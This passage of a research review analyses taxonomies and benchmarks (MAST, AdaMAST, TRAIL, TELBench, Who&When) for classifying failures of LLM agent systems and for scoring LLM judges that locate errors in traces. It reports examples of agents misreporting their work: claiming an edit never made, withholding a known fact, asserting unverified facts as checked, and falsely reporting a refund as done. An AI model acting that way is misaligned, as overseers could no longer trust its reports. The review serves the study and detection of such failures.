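Cemri and colleagues illustrate information withholding with an AppWorld run that also contains a grounding error. A supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent opened the documentation, which described the username as the account's phone number, but still tried to log in with the email address. When the login failed, it reported that the credentials were incorrect and asked for the right ones, without mentioning the phone number. The MAST label correctly records that the phone agent withheld information, but not that it had already acted against an observation it had just received, which *ACCORD* would call an "overlooked" failure.

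In another of their examples, labeled premature termination, an agent claimed to have made an edit that it never made. The label is defensible because the work did stop too early, but a reader counting fabricated claims like this one would have no reason to look there. The category "Fail to ask for clarification" probably contains more of them, since an agent that proceeds on a wrong assumption often states it as fact.

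Other researchers have put hallucination elsewhere in the list. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring multi-agent runs as they happen, links it to conversation reset, task derailment and reasoning–action mismatch. Only the last is among the three modes above. In the case closest to a grounding error in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, later agents in a chain committed to a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had supplied any real evidence. The paper classifies this as inadequate checking, which reasonably describes how the error survived but not how the confidence arose.

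Cemri and colleagues point out that information can be missing because an agent withheld it, ignored input, lost the history or had a very long context. They found correlations of up to 0.63 between failure modes with similar symptoms, and they warn that an automated judge may confuse these modes. The problem is worse for grounding errors, because the judge has no correct label to choose.

### The case for leaving hallucination out

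Cemri and colleagues deliberately left hallucination out of MAST because they regard it as a limitation of the underlying model, and they wanted to find failures that system designers can fix. They conjecture that better models alone will not remove the failure modes in MAST, and they compare agent systems to human organisations, which can fail catastrophically through bad structure even when their members are competent. They also left out inefficiency, such as when two AppWorld agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs that a single call could have returned.

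To support the argument, they changed ChatDev's design but kept its model, GPT-4o, and the user's prompts the same. The original design succeeded on 25.0% of the tasks in ProgramDev, a set of small programming jobs such as writing a chess game. Clearer role instructions raised this to 34.4%. In a separate change, they let the workflow loop back and added a check against the task's overall aim to the existing checks on the code, which raised success from 25.0% to 40.6%.

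These three percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32 tasks. If each version ran once on 32 tasks, the larger gain is five tasks. In the most favourable case, where the new version solved everything the old one had solved plus five more, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (½)⁵, or about 0.06. The baseline is uncertain too, since the April version of the paper also gives ChatDev's success rate on ProgramDev as 33.3%, and against that figure the clearer role instructions gained almost nothing.

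Still, design probably makes some difference. ChatDev's original checks were often superficial. One chess program passed every review even though it accepted illegal moves, because the reviewing agent checked the comments and whether the code compiled but didn't test the program against the rules of chess. A model can review code more thoroughly than this if instructed to.

However, the fact that a design change prevents a failure doesn't show that the failure wasn't a hallucination. A reviewer that runs the program will also catch a programmer agent that falsely reports a working feature. The second agent in *ACCORD*, which checks the facts before each write, is also a design change, and many of the failures it was meant to prevent were grounding errors. A taxonomy organised around whether a designer can fix a failure therefore can't be used to count the failures in which an agent contradicted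 its evidence.

Cemri and colleagues call the gains insufficient. Even the best version of ChatDev failed on 59.4% of the tasks. The experiment cannot separate failures due to the model from failures due to design flaws that nobody had yet fixed.

### A larger corpus, with labels for evidence

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) did include labels for the use of evidence in their taxonomy. They ran 7,300 debates in which three, five or seven agents answered a question separately, then saw each other's answers and revised their own, usually for at most five rounds. The questions came from eight datasets covering finance, medicine, ethics, code and general knowledge, including the HotpotQA questions that Yao and colleagues had used. Some teams were given tools or retrieved documents. They built the taxonomy from the 3,211 debates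 that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each failure on a "card" and proposed three to eight short tags with supporting evidence. People did not read most of these runs. The model sorted the tags into six broad categories that the researchers had fixed in advance, and software clustered the tags that fitted none of them so that new labels could be added. The procedure produced 26 specific labels, and a run could receive several.

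The human check was larger than MAST's. Before seeing the taxonomy, three annotators read each of 200 randomly drawn failures and described in their own words what had gone wrong. Of the errors they described, 93.4% matched one of the taxonomy's specific labels. This tests the taxonomy's coverage, which kappa among annotators who already share a list of labels does not measure. When the annotators then used the taxonomy, the overlap between their sets of labels (labels in common divided by all labels used) was 0.73 for the specific labels and 0.82 for the broad categories.

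Most failures involved the group's handling of errors. In 94.9% of failed debates the agents failed to recover from a mistake or a disagreement, and in 83.4% they reached their joint decision in a flawed way. Failures in using tools or evidence occurred in 44.5%. Several labels come close to the definition of a grounding error:

| Label | Failed debates | Share of 3,211 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported assumption or guessing | 764 | 23.8% |
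| Weak, fabricated or unsupported evidence | 567 | 17.7% |
| Tool or evidence result ignored or not shared | 300 | 9.3% |
| Tool or evidence output misread | 14 | 0.4% |

A debate can have more than one of these labels, so the share with at least one is between 24% (if the smaller groups all fall within the largest) and 51% (if no debate has two). Unlike the MAST figures, these are shares of runs. However, some of the cases are not grounding errors, because an agent that reads a result correctly but fails to tell the others has said nothing false.

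The low count of 14 misread outputs is hard to trust, because Xu and colleagues found that models often discard correct program results. Some misreadings may have been counted under another label, "evidence retrieval or mapping failure", which covers agents that connect a retrieved passage to the wrong entity and was applied to 715 debates. The San Marco run, in which an agent treated a passage about a district of Venice as if it were about a board game, would probably get that label. The procedure may also miss misreadings at its first stage, since a summary of why a debate failed can easily omit the exact words of a tool result. And in many of the debates, agents had little to misread because they were given only the question. Pitre and colleagues note that their corpus does not capture long tasks with heavy tool use.

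They also measured saturation, or how many runs one must read before the list stops growing. They drew random samples of different sizes and checked which labels appeared at least once. Samples of 50 runs contained every broad category and 80.8% of the specific labels, or about 21 of the 26. The share rose to 95.4% with 500 runs and 99.2% with 2,000. The label for misread output was among the slowest to appear.

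If 14 of 3,211 runs have a label, a random sample of 50 has about a 20% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has about a 49% chance. If misreadings were equally rare in the MAST corpus, its annotators could have read all 150 traces without seeing one. They could still have reached theoretical saturation, because finding nothing new in the last few dozen traces shows only that the common errors have already appeared.

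Even these figures overstate what a small sample would reveal, because Pitre and colleagues resampled runs that already had labels from a finished taxonomy. A person reading 50 unlabelled runs would also have to notice the error and decide that it needed its own name. The quick recovery of the broad categories is even weaker evidence that a small sample is enough, since the researchers had chosen those categories themselves.

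For comparison, Pitre and colleagues had a model list the errors in 500 debates that had ended with the right answer, without telling it the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Tool and evidence errors occurred in 39% of the successful debates and 38% of the failed ones, whereas agents persisted in a wrong framing in 8% of the successful debates and 60% of the failed ones. The similar rates of tool and evidence errors may be partly due to the method, because the failed debates were analyzed with a different prompt, which assumed a failure and asked for its causes. They therefore interpret only the large gaps. But errors in using evidence were clearly common in debates that ended with the right answer, as they were in the web-browsing runs of Nam and colleagues.

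The two kinds of failure may be connected. Groups that agreed too early later ignored a tool result in 11.6% of cases, 2.79 times the rate in comparable debates without early agreement. An agent in a team can disregard evidence because the others have already agreed on an answer, which cannot happen in single-agent studies. But early agreement may not be the cause here, since hard questions might produce both failures. Giving the agents retrieval had a clearer effect. On the two datasets whose questions require several facts, it cut the failure rate on the same questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

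### A separate taxonomy for each system

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the MAST team, argues that no fixed list of failures is enough. It presents AdaMAST, a program that reads the traces of one agent system and writes a taxonomy for that system alone. Every taxonomy has the same three headings, based on where a repair would go. System-level failures call for changes to the software around the agents, role-specific failures for changes to one agent's job, and domain-specific failures for more knowledge of the subject. An LLM writes all the codes under these headings. One system with several agents received 13 role-specific codes, while a simple solver-verifier pair received none.

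Before anyone uses the taxonomy, four LLM annotators test it on five unseen traces. They look for errors separately, compare their findings, and assign codes with some discussion. If their average kappa for the broad type of failure is below 0.75, the program merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again on new traces, for up to five rounds. This is the MAST procedure with models in place of people, and it has the same limitation. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement shows the codes are used consistently, not that they are correct. As an outside check, they used TRAIL, a set of expert-annotated traces. Models using the AdaMAST codes matched the experts' broad labels with a kappa of 0.682, compared with 0.516 for TRAIL's own categories.

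Their main argument for separate taxonomies is that the lists differ so much between domains. They built taxonomies for six domains and measured the overlap between each pair as the number of shared codes divided by the number of distinct codes in the two lists combined, which averaged 0.14. They argue that if a general checklist were sufficient, the program would produce much the same list for every domain. When they mapped the codes onto broad families of failure, the overlap rose to 0.50.

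The 0.14 overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much two taxonomies overlap when the program writes both for the same system. If the model worded its codes differently each time, the overlap would be low even for identical failures. The rise to 0.50 suggests that much of the difference is in how finely the codes divide the same failures.

More direct evidence comes from three tests that put both kinds of list to the same use. In the first, a program repeatedly redesigned an agent system, guided by a diagnosis of its failures. In the second, coding agents checked their own work against a list as they ran. In the third, a judge used a list to choose the best of five finished runs.

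| Use | Fixed MAST list | AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning a system, OlympiadBench (655 problems) | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| Self-checks in Claude Code, SWE-bench Verified Mini (150 sessions) | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| Self-checks in SWE-agent, SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 tasks) | 68% | 70% |
| Choosing among runs of terminus-2, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Choosing among runs of Claude Code, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.0% | 72.4% |
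| Choosing among runs of ForgeCode, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88.8% | 89.9% |

AdaMAST does better in every comparison, which is more persuasive than any single result. The SWE-agent result is a difference of one task, and the Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with differences of four, three and one tasks. The OlympiadBench figures come from one search with each list, and another search might have given different results. Most of the benefit in SWE-agent came from having a list at all. It solved 60% of the tasks when checking against free-text reflections, 68% with the fixed MAST list, and 70% with the tailored one.

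Counting the tailored codes also helps distinguish passing runs from failing ones. On 17 tasks where ForgeCode sometimes passed and sometimes failed, passing runs had a median of three failure codes and failing runs had four. Choosing the run with the fewest codes would succeed on 67% of these tasks, compared with 58% for a random choice. As in the debates, most successful runs contain something a labeller will mark as an error.

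### Shared and system-specific labels

The case for tailored codes is strong when the goal is to repair a particular system. One of the codes for Claude Code, "Verify ignored import or syntax errors", names a specific grounding error, in which the agent disregards an error message it received in its checking phase, so the developer can see where to intervene. "Incorrect verification" covers the same event but is much less helpful.

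New kinds of system also produce failures that are missing from older taxonomies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep private information from one another. Two of its five failure modes for finding and delegating to other agents have no counterpart in MAST. In this setting, an act that serves one person faithfully can also be a failure towards another. Withholding information is presumably the clearest case, since it is an error among agents that share a workspace but may be a duty among agents that do not.

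A shared list lets people compare results. If one system has a code for ignored syntax errors and another has a code for misquoted search results, nobody can say which is better grounded. A tailored list may not even allow comparison over time. By the 92nd redesign in the longest AdaMAST experiment, the program had revised its list twice, and 12 of the 28 codes in use midway no longer occurred. The number of codes triggered per redesign stayed about the same. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the failures became less serious, because a severity-weighted score fell by 23%. That may be so, but a raw count made with a changing list could not have established it.

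The two approaches are compatible if the specific codes are grouped under shared families, as the mapping that raised the overlap to 0.50 suggests. For grounding errors, the choice of families matters more than whether the codes are fixed or tailored. MAST groups failures by the part of the system's design that is at fault, and AdaMAST groups them by where a repair would go. Grounding errors can therefore be split across families, with ignored error messages under roles, invented tool results under the surrounding software, and misused formulas under subject knowledge. To count them together, annotators would also need to label whether each run contains a grounding error.

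## Traces with every error marked

The MAST annotators recorded which failure modes a trace contained, but not where each error occurred. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators attached every error they found to a span. TRAIL contains 148 traces with 1,987 spans. The annotators marked 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per trace, and 575 of the spans (29%) contain at least one error. Only four traces contain none.

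### How the annotators worked

The traces come from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, and SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs to fix in open-source software. On GAIA, a manager agent delegated searches to a second agent, and both ran on OpenAI's o3-mini. On SWE-bench, a single agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted through a Python interpreter.

Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging read the model calls and tool calls in order. For each error they recorded the span, a category, the evidence, a description and the impact (low, medium or high). They also scored the whole trace from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reliability and planning. Annotation took about 30 minutes for a GAIA trace and 40 for a SWE-bench trace. Four rounds of checking brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes per trace.

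*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym et al., 2026) reproduces a GAIA trace in which the agent had to find airflow figures for two devices in a YouTube video. The search agent made malformed calls to its scrolling tool and found no figures, but the manager agent answered "1325, 1250" anyway. The annotators marked a poor search, excessive tool calls, a formatting error and a hallucination.

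To measure agreement, Deshpande and colleagues had reviewers check the labels on 63 traces. The reviewers changed 5.63% of 444 SWE-bench spans and 5.31% of 697 GAIA spans, or about 62 spans in total. Deshpande and colleagues call this high agreement, but the reviewers started from existing labels and most spans contain no error, so there was little to change. If 29% of the reviewed spans contained errors, as in the whole dataset, and every change affected one of these, the reviewers changed nearly one in five of the spans marked with an error. Hallucinations without a tool accounted for 21% of the revisions on SWE-bench and 23% on GAIA, though a common label will naturally be revised more often than a rare one.

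### Three labels for grounding errors

*Introducing TRAIL*, a post by the benchmark's maker, Patronus AI, summarises the taxonomy as 20 error types in three groups (reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination). Three of the reasoning types cover grounding errors. The examples here are invented variations on the order run.

| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language-only hallucination | A fabricated or ungrounded statement that conflicts with real-world knowledge | Stating the shop's delivery times without looking them up |
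| Tool-related hallucination | Inventing a tool's output or abilities | Reporting a shipping record without having opened it |
| Tool output misinterpretation | Making assumptions about a tool's output, or using it in the wrong context | Reading "pending" as "shipped" |

In practice, the language-only hallucination label is close to the evidence-set definition. Its own definition suggests a factual error, but the annotators did not check facts outside the trace. In one SWE-bench run, the agent wrote that a variable did not seem to contain the expected file paths, and the annotator objected that the agent had no evidence for this and had not looked further.

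The text of the paper gives no separate counts for the three grounding labels, but its other figures set an upper limit. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%. The remaining 488 are spread across 18 types, which include the three grounding labels as well as repeated tool calls, poor searches and drifting from the goal. Grounding errors are therefore less than 58% of the total, and probably far less. Each may still do more harm than a formatting or instruction error. About 44% of the formatting and instruction errors had low impact, whereas Deshpande and colleagues report that hallucinations greatly affected the agents' behaviour.

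Some grounding errors appear under other labels. In a trace that Madvil and colleagues examined, the agent skipped its planned search and answered from memory. The annotators marked the span as both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance", and their description of the goal deviation mentions a fabricated output. A count based on the three grounding labels would miss this error. Overlaps like this may help explain why the AdaMAST codes of Cemri and colleagues matched the experts' labels better than TRAIL's own categories did.

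The shares also depend on how the traces were made. Deshpande and colleagues wanted to introduce errors, so they limited the length of the SWE-bench agent's output and gave it instructions that forced it to explore. The annotator filed one error, a breach of a 500-character limit on printing, under "context handling failures" instead of "instruction non-compliance", so leaving out one category would not remove the provoked errors.

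Even the comparison between the two agents changes with the unit. The paper's table of spans lists 4.9 errors per trace for GAIA and 8.3 for SWE-bench, but 0.59 errors per span for GAIA and 0.25 for SWE-bench. The SWE-bench agent made more errors per task because its runs were much longer. Its errors were also milder. From the counts in Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, 47% of the GAIA errors had high impact, compared with 11% of the SWE-bench errors. (The totals vary slightly: the table of spans has 835 errors and Jia and colleagues count 809.)

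### Scoring a judge against the marks

TRAIL is also a test for LLM judges. A judge reads a trace and lists the errors, giving a span and a category for each. Madvil and colleagues, who follow TRAIL's reporting protocol, define three measures:

- Location accuracy is the share of the spans flagged by the judge that the annotators also marked.
- Joint accuracy is the share of the judge's reported errors that match an annotated error in both span and category.
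- Category F1 ignores location. For each category, it combines precision (how many of the judge's labels are right) with recall (how many of the annotators' labels the judge found). The categories are then averaged, with more weight for common ones.

Suppose the shop in the order run requires the order number in every email and a closing tag after every final answer. The agent leaves out both. The nine spans alternate between model calls and tool calls, and the false date first appears in span 5.

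| Span | Annotators | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5: note with the false date | Tool output misinterpretation | Language-only hallucination |
| 7: email without order number | Instruction non-compliance | (nothing) |
| 9: answer without closing tag | Formatting error | Formatting error |

The judge flagged two spans, and both are marked as errors in the trace, so its location accuracy is 100%. It gave one of them the right category, so its joint accuracy is 50%. Its F1 scores are 1 for formatting and 0 for the other two categories, which average to a category F1 of 0.33.

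If the judge had reported only the missing tag, its location and joint accuracy would both be 100%, and its category F1 would still be 0.33. As defined here, neither accuracy measure penalises missed errors, so a judge that overlooks every grounding error can score well on both.

### Scores since 2025

The best model in the original study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a joint accuracy of 18.3% on GAIA and 5.0% on SWE-bench. One difficulty was the length of the traces, which averaged about 287,000 tokens (word fragments, as counted by GPT-4.1's tokenizer) on GAIA and 617,000 on SWE-bench. The longest was 7.5 million tokens. Three of the eight models could not process the SWE-bench traces. Scores tended to be lower on longer traces, with a correlation of −0.38 between length and location accuracy and −0.29 between length and joint accuracy.

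Deshpande and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3 at different levels of reasoning effort. In their table, its location and category scores fell as they reduced the effort, but its joint accuracy was highest at medium effort (10.4%, against 9.2% at high effort). They nonetheless report that all three scores fell, and conclude from this that more reasoning helps.

The judges were comparatively good at recognising some grounding errors. Their F1 scores for language-only hallucinations ranged from 0.14 to 0.59, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.67 for misread tool output. Nearly every judge scored zero on context handling failures.

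Patronus AI's *TRAIL* leaderboard had no entries later than May 2025 when archived in August 2026, so later scores come from teams testing their own methods. *AgentCompass* (2025), which analyses traces in several stages, outperformed the single prompt mainly on GAIA. The best published scores come from a framework by Madvil and colleagues at the evaluation company Deepchecks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge.

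| Judge and method | Location accuracy (GAIA / SWE-bench) | Category F1 (GAIA / SWE-bench) | Joint accuracy (GAIA / SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one prompt (2025) | 54.6% / 23.8% | 0.389 / 0.148 | 18.3% / 5.0% |
| *AgentCompass* (2025) | 65.7% / 25.0% | 0.309 / 0.232 | 23.9% / 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one prompt (2026) | 25.9% / 7.2% | 0.238 / 0.330 | 8.7% / 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one prompt (2026) | 33.6% / 0.0% | 0.352 / 0.410 | 10.6% / 0.0% |
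| GPT-5.4, one prompt (2026) | 29.2% / 7.0% | 0.434 / 0.504 | 14.6% / 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span (2026) | 82.3% / 86.0% | 0.547 / 0.698 | 61.6% / 63.8% |

Their framework splits the judge's work into separate checks instead of having it read a whole trace for errors in one pass. For each model call, the judge scores from 1 to 5 how well the output follows its instructions and how sound its reasoning is. For each tool call, it scores whether the call achieved its purpose. A span fails if a score is below a threshold, and the failure passes up to the agent that made the call. The framework also checks each agent's whole run for problems that don't show up in any single span, such as repeated calls or departures from the plan. A second model then translates the results into TRAIL's categories.

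GPT-5.4 was the judge in both cases, so the gap between 1.4% and 63.8% on SWE-bench is good evidence that the method matters. Madvil and colleagues go further and conclude that methodology, not model capability, is the bottleneck. But the one-prompt scores are strangely low. The paper's span table lists errors in 192 of the 1,010 SWE-bench spans, so flagging spans at random should give a location accuracy of about 19%. GPT-5.4 scored 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero. The models may have detected the errors but copied the wrong span identifiers from a very long file. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse on GAIA than its predecessor had a year earlier, which suggests that the prompts or the scoring differed between the two studies. The 2026 one-prompt scores also leave out 6% to 8.5% of GAIA traces and 23% to 29% of SWE-bench traces, which were too long for the models.

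A judge can match the annotators even when its explanation misses the error. In the airflow trace, the judge gave a score of 2 to the span that first supplied invented figures, but its explanation was that the agent had "responsibly provided approximate values". The check of the whole run did label the answer fabricated.

Jia and colleagues measured what share of the errors marked by annotators LLM judges can find. They used a separate judge, built on Claude Sonnet 4, for each aspect of a run, such as the quality of the plan or the consistency of each step with earlier context. On half of the GAIA traces, these judges together found 95% of the 281 marked errors and located 86%, while a single judge found 55% and located 49%. False alarms don't lower these figures, and missed errors don't lower the location and joint accuracy reported by Madvil and colleagues, so the two sets of results can't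 be ranked against each other.

### Errors that affect the answer

TELBench, the deep-research benchmark, marks fewer kinds of error on far more runs. Wang, Feng and colleagues ran 465 research tasks with three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in two agent frameworks, for 2,790 runs in total. Experts marked a span as an error only if it introduced, relied on or finalised a faulty judgement that affected the path to the answer. By that standard, 67.7% of the runs contained an error, compared with 97% in TRAIL, which counts a missing tag as an error.

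The error types came from free-text explanations. Three language models described why each marked span was wrong, without a list of types to choose from. After cleaning, this produced 4,631 short descriptions. A program divided these into 58 batches, had a model propose ten types for each batch, and merged the proposals in three rounds. The researchers then combined synonyms and separated types that only looked alike. The result was 18 error types in six families, and every marked span received exactly one type.

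Two of the families are especially relevant to grounding. "Evidence grounding" covers unverified sources, misused sources and unsupported commitments. "Entity mapping" covers facts attached to the wrong person or thing, which would include the ReAct agent's San Marco error. An agent made a similar mistake on a snooker question in TELBench. It had to find a match whose loser had turned professional within a certain period, but it used the year the winner turned professional.

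Evidence gaps were the most frequent error, but runs with them were less likely to fail than runs with some rarer errors, such as omitting checks or searching among the wrong candidates. The text gives no percentage for evidence gaps or wrong entities.

Marking every span also makes it possible to calculate an error rate for each stage of the work. Only 2.9% of retrieval spans contained an error, compared with 60.5% of decision spans and 51.8% of spans that produced the final answer. Wang, Feng and colleagues infer that many failures come from how agents commit to information rather than from searching itself. That is plausible, but their marking rules make the contrast larger. They don't mark failed searches or tentative guesses as errors, so a retrieval span can hardly be marked unless the agent also commits to something in it.

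The judge test used 1,000 runs, selected because each had at least one clear error. With a single prompt, the judges' F1 for error spans was between 21.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 33.9% (GPT-5.4). The paper's own method, DRIFT, has the judge list the claims the agent relied on, check whether the trace supports each one, and follow where the agent used it later. This raised F1 to between 48.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 54.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). General-purpose coding agents gave mixed results. For example, OpenAI's Codex lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 from 22.5% to 12.1%.

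Part of DRIFT's advantage may come from the instructions. The single prompt included an instruction to prefer a sparse set of error spans, which would make the judge miss more errors. DRIFT also looks for unsupported claims that the agent went on to use, which is nearly what the experts marked. Because every test run contains an error, the benchmark does not measure how often a judge would report an error in a run that has none.

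Finding the earliest error was much harder. Even with DRIFT, the judges identified it in only 19.9% to 24.1% of runs, and in 7% to 12% of the hard ones. In the snooker run, most judges without DRIFT found the confusion of winner and loser but missed the point, six spans earlier, where the agent had settled on the wrong match. (A label for the decisive step, which other benchmarks use, asks for a single error that caused the failure.)

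### Cost, rare types and unclear limits

Marking every error reveals problems even in runs that a study of failures would exclude. Madvil and colleagues found 44 TRAIL traces with marked errors and an overall score of at least 3.5 out of 5. Three had a perfect score, and in one the only marked error was a missing tag at the end of a plan. In TELBench, 6.3% of the spans in successful runs were errors, compared with 17.4% in failed runs. A single label per run can't show this difference in error rate, or whether an error was isolated or repeated.

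Marking every error takes a lot of work. Annotating the TRAIL traces took about 277 hours, at 110 to 120 minutes each. At that rate, the 1,642 traces in the final MAST dataset would take about 3,000 hours. Seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on the TELBench runs, or at least 45 minutes per run, even though models had already proposed the errors.

Even after all this work, the rarer types have few examples. Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026), in *Agentic CLEAR*, note that TRAIL's 12 reasoning and planning types account for 94% of the labels, which leaves only a handful for each of the eight system execution types. The imbalance also inflates the scores of weak judges. When Yehudai and colleagues used GPT-5 to predict which reasoning and planning errors occurred in each GAIA trace, it reached an F1 of 0.497 over all labels, while always naming the four most common types scored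 0.459. The gap was much larger when every type was weighted equally, with GPT-5 at 0.459 and the fixed guess at 0.199.

More annotators alone would not settle what counts as an error or where to mark it. TRAIL's prompt for judges asks for only the first instance of most errors, but in one trace the annotators marked the same malformed scrolling call in four consecutive steps. They attached it to the tool call in the first two steps and to the model call in the other two. Elsewhere, they marked an agent as repeating a search with empty parameters. According to Madvil and colleagues, the agent had searched twice with real queries, and had shortened the second because the tool recommended a less specific one. A judge that read this trace correctly would lose points for not reporting the marked error.

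TELBench has a different problem, because its expert annotators could see the reference answer. One question was about the fruit in a painting, and the agent relied on a description that mentioned watermelon, pears and lemons. The annotators marked this as an error because the description omitted bananas, which were in the reference answer. If the reference answer had been pears and lemons, they might well have left the same span unmarked.

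In another run, a helper agent reported that a historian had given seven talks on the siege of Leningrad, but no visible search supported this. The main agent repeated the claim and said it had verified the number. The experts marked both agents' spans, although the final answer was correct. Under the evidence-set definition, the helper's report is an observation for the main agent, so the main agent is faithful when it repeats the number, and only its claim to have verified the number is ungrounded.

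## Benchmarks that ask which step caused the failure

The annotators of TRAIL and TELBench marked every error in a trace, but this does not show which error made the run fail. In another group of benchmarks, annotators name one responsible step in each failed run, and LLM judges try to name the same one. Judges usually succeed in fewer than half of the runs. The task is hard partly because of the labels. Researchers define the responsible step in different ways, and annotators have to imagine how a run would have gone if one step had been different.

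### The decisive step and its rivals

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step by a counterfactual. Take a failed run τ, replace step t with a correct one, continue the run from there, and call the result τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The decisive step is the earliest t that turns failure into success:

t* = min { t : τ⁽ᵗ⁾ succeeds }

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the first mistake, which is the earliest step that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, even if the agent later repaired it. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first unrecoverable failure. All three can be different steps, as in an invented run where a shop's agent has to refund Ms Ortiz for a blue lamp.

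| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find orders for Ortiz | 4471: blue lamp, $80; 4417: red lamp, $60 |
| 2 | Start a refund form with the amount $90 | form: $90, no order number |
| 3 | Change the amount to $80 | form: $80, no order number |
| 4 | Enter order number 4417 | form: $80, order 4417 (red lamp) |
| 5 | Submit the form | refund sent, cannot be reversed |
| 6 | Final answer: "I have refunded the blue lamp." | (none) |

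The first mistake is a grounding error at step 2, where the agent enters $90 instead of the $80 in the record. It corrects this at step 3, so getting step 2 right would only have made the run shorter. The decisive step is step 4, a second grounding error, which caused the failure. If the agent had entered 4471 there, submitting the form would have refunded the right lamp. The first unrecoverable step is step 5, because the agent could have edited the form until then.

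This reading assumes that correcting a step changes only what depends on it. The formal definition in Zhang and colleagues is looser, with the actions after the replaced step "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in nearly every run. If the agent gets step 2 right and then does everything else correctly, the refund succeeds. Liu, Yang and colleagues use almost the same formula in *AgentHallu* but let the run continue from the corrected step, and a language model may choose differently each time. After a corrected step 2, the agent might enter the right order number in three reruns out of ten, and the definition does not specify how many successes are enough.

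The formula also may not identify any step. If a run contains two independent errors and either is enough to make it fail, correcting only one still leaves a failed run. Such runs are not rare, since Wang, Wen and colleagues found a second independent fault in more than a third of the failures they studied.

### Labels without reruns

In practice, annotators decide by reading the recorded run. Following the guidelines in Zhang and colleagues, they choose the agent directly responsible for the failure, "allow for some subjectivity", and then choose one of that agent's steps. If several agents made mistakes, annotators choose the one that made the most serious mistake. That choice depends on severity, whereas the formula selects the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run.

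AgentHallu's annotators checked whether a candidate step introduced a factual error that distorted the outcome or only passed on an earlier error. If it passed one on, they traced that error to its source. Barke and colleagues had annotators mark every failure in a run first, then choose the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. Barke and colleagues also describe their target as the point where recovery becomes impossible, which can be a later step. In the refund run, the agent did not recover from the failure at step 4, but it could have done so until step 5.

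The three annotators in the study by Zhang and colleagues spent about 84 hours labeling 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

### Who&When

Those 184 failed runs make up Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When. The tasks come from GAIA and from AssistantBench, another set of questions that require web research. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for that question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents for browsing, files and code. These runs have up to 130 steps.

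The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, used three methods to find the agent and step responsible for the failure. In the all-at-once method, it read the whole log and named both. In the step-by-step method, it read the log from the beginning and stopped at the first step it labeled wrong. In binary search, it chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error and repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained. Half of the tests included the correct answer to the task, and the figures below are averages over all the tests.

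| Method | Agent accuracy, mean of both groups | Step accuracy, generated teams | Step accuracy, Magentic-One | Step accuracy, mean of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 20.3% | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 11.6% |

The two headline figures, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, therefore come from different methods. The step figure is also barely better than guessing. When each group is weighted by its number of runs, the step-by-step method scores 16.5% and a random guess scores 14.4%. When the step-by-step judge wasn't given the correct answer, it found the right step in 15.3% of runs by generated teams, which is worse than guessing. Its best result on Magentic-One, 8.8%, corresponds to 5 correct steps out of 57.

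The three methods also give the judge different questions. With the all-at-once prompt, the judge has to find where the responsible agent first made a mistake. With the binary search prompt, it has to find the most critical mistake, and with the step-by-step prompt, it has to decide whether the latest action contains an error that could hinder the work. Zhang and colleagues explain the differences in accuracy by how much of the log the judge has to read at once. They may be right, but they didn't test all three methods with the same question.

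Many wrong answers were close to the labeled step. On the Magentic-One runs, the all-at-once judge came within five steps of the label 43.1% of the time, and the step-by-step judge 33.6%. A developer might find a five-step margin acceptable on a run of 100 steps. Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and on the longest runs (93 to 130 steps) all methods found the exact step very rarely, if at all.

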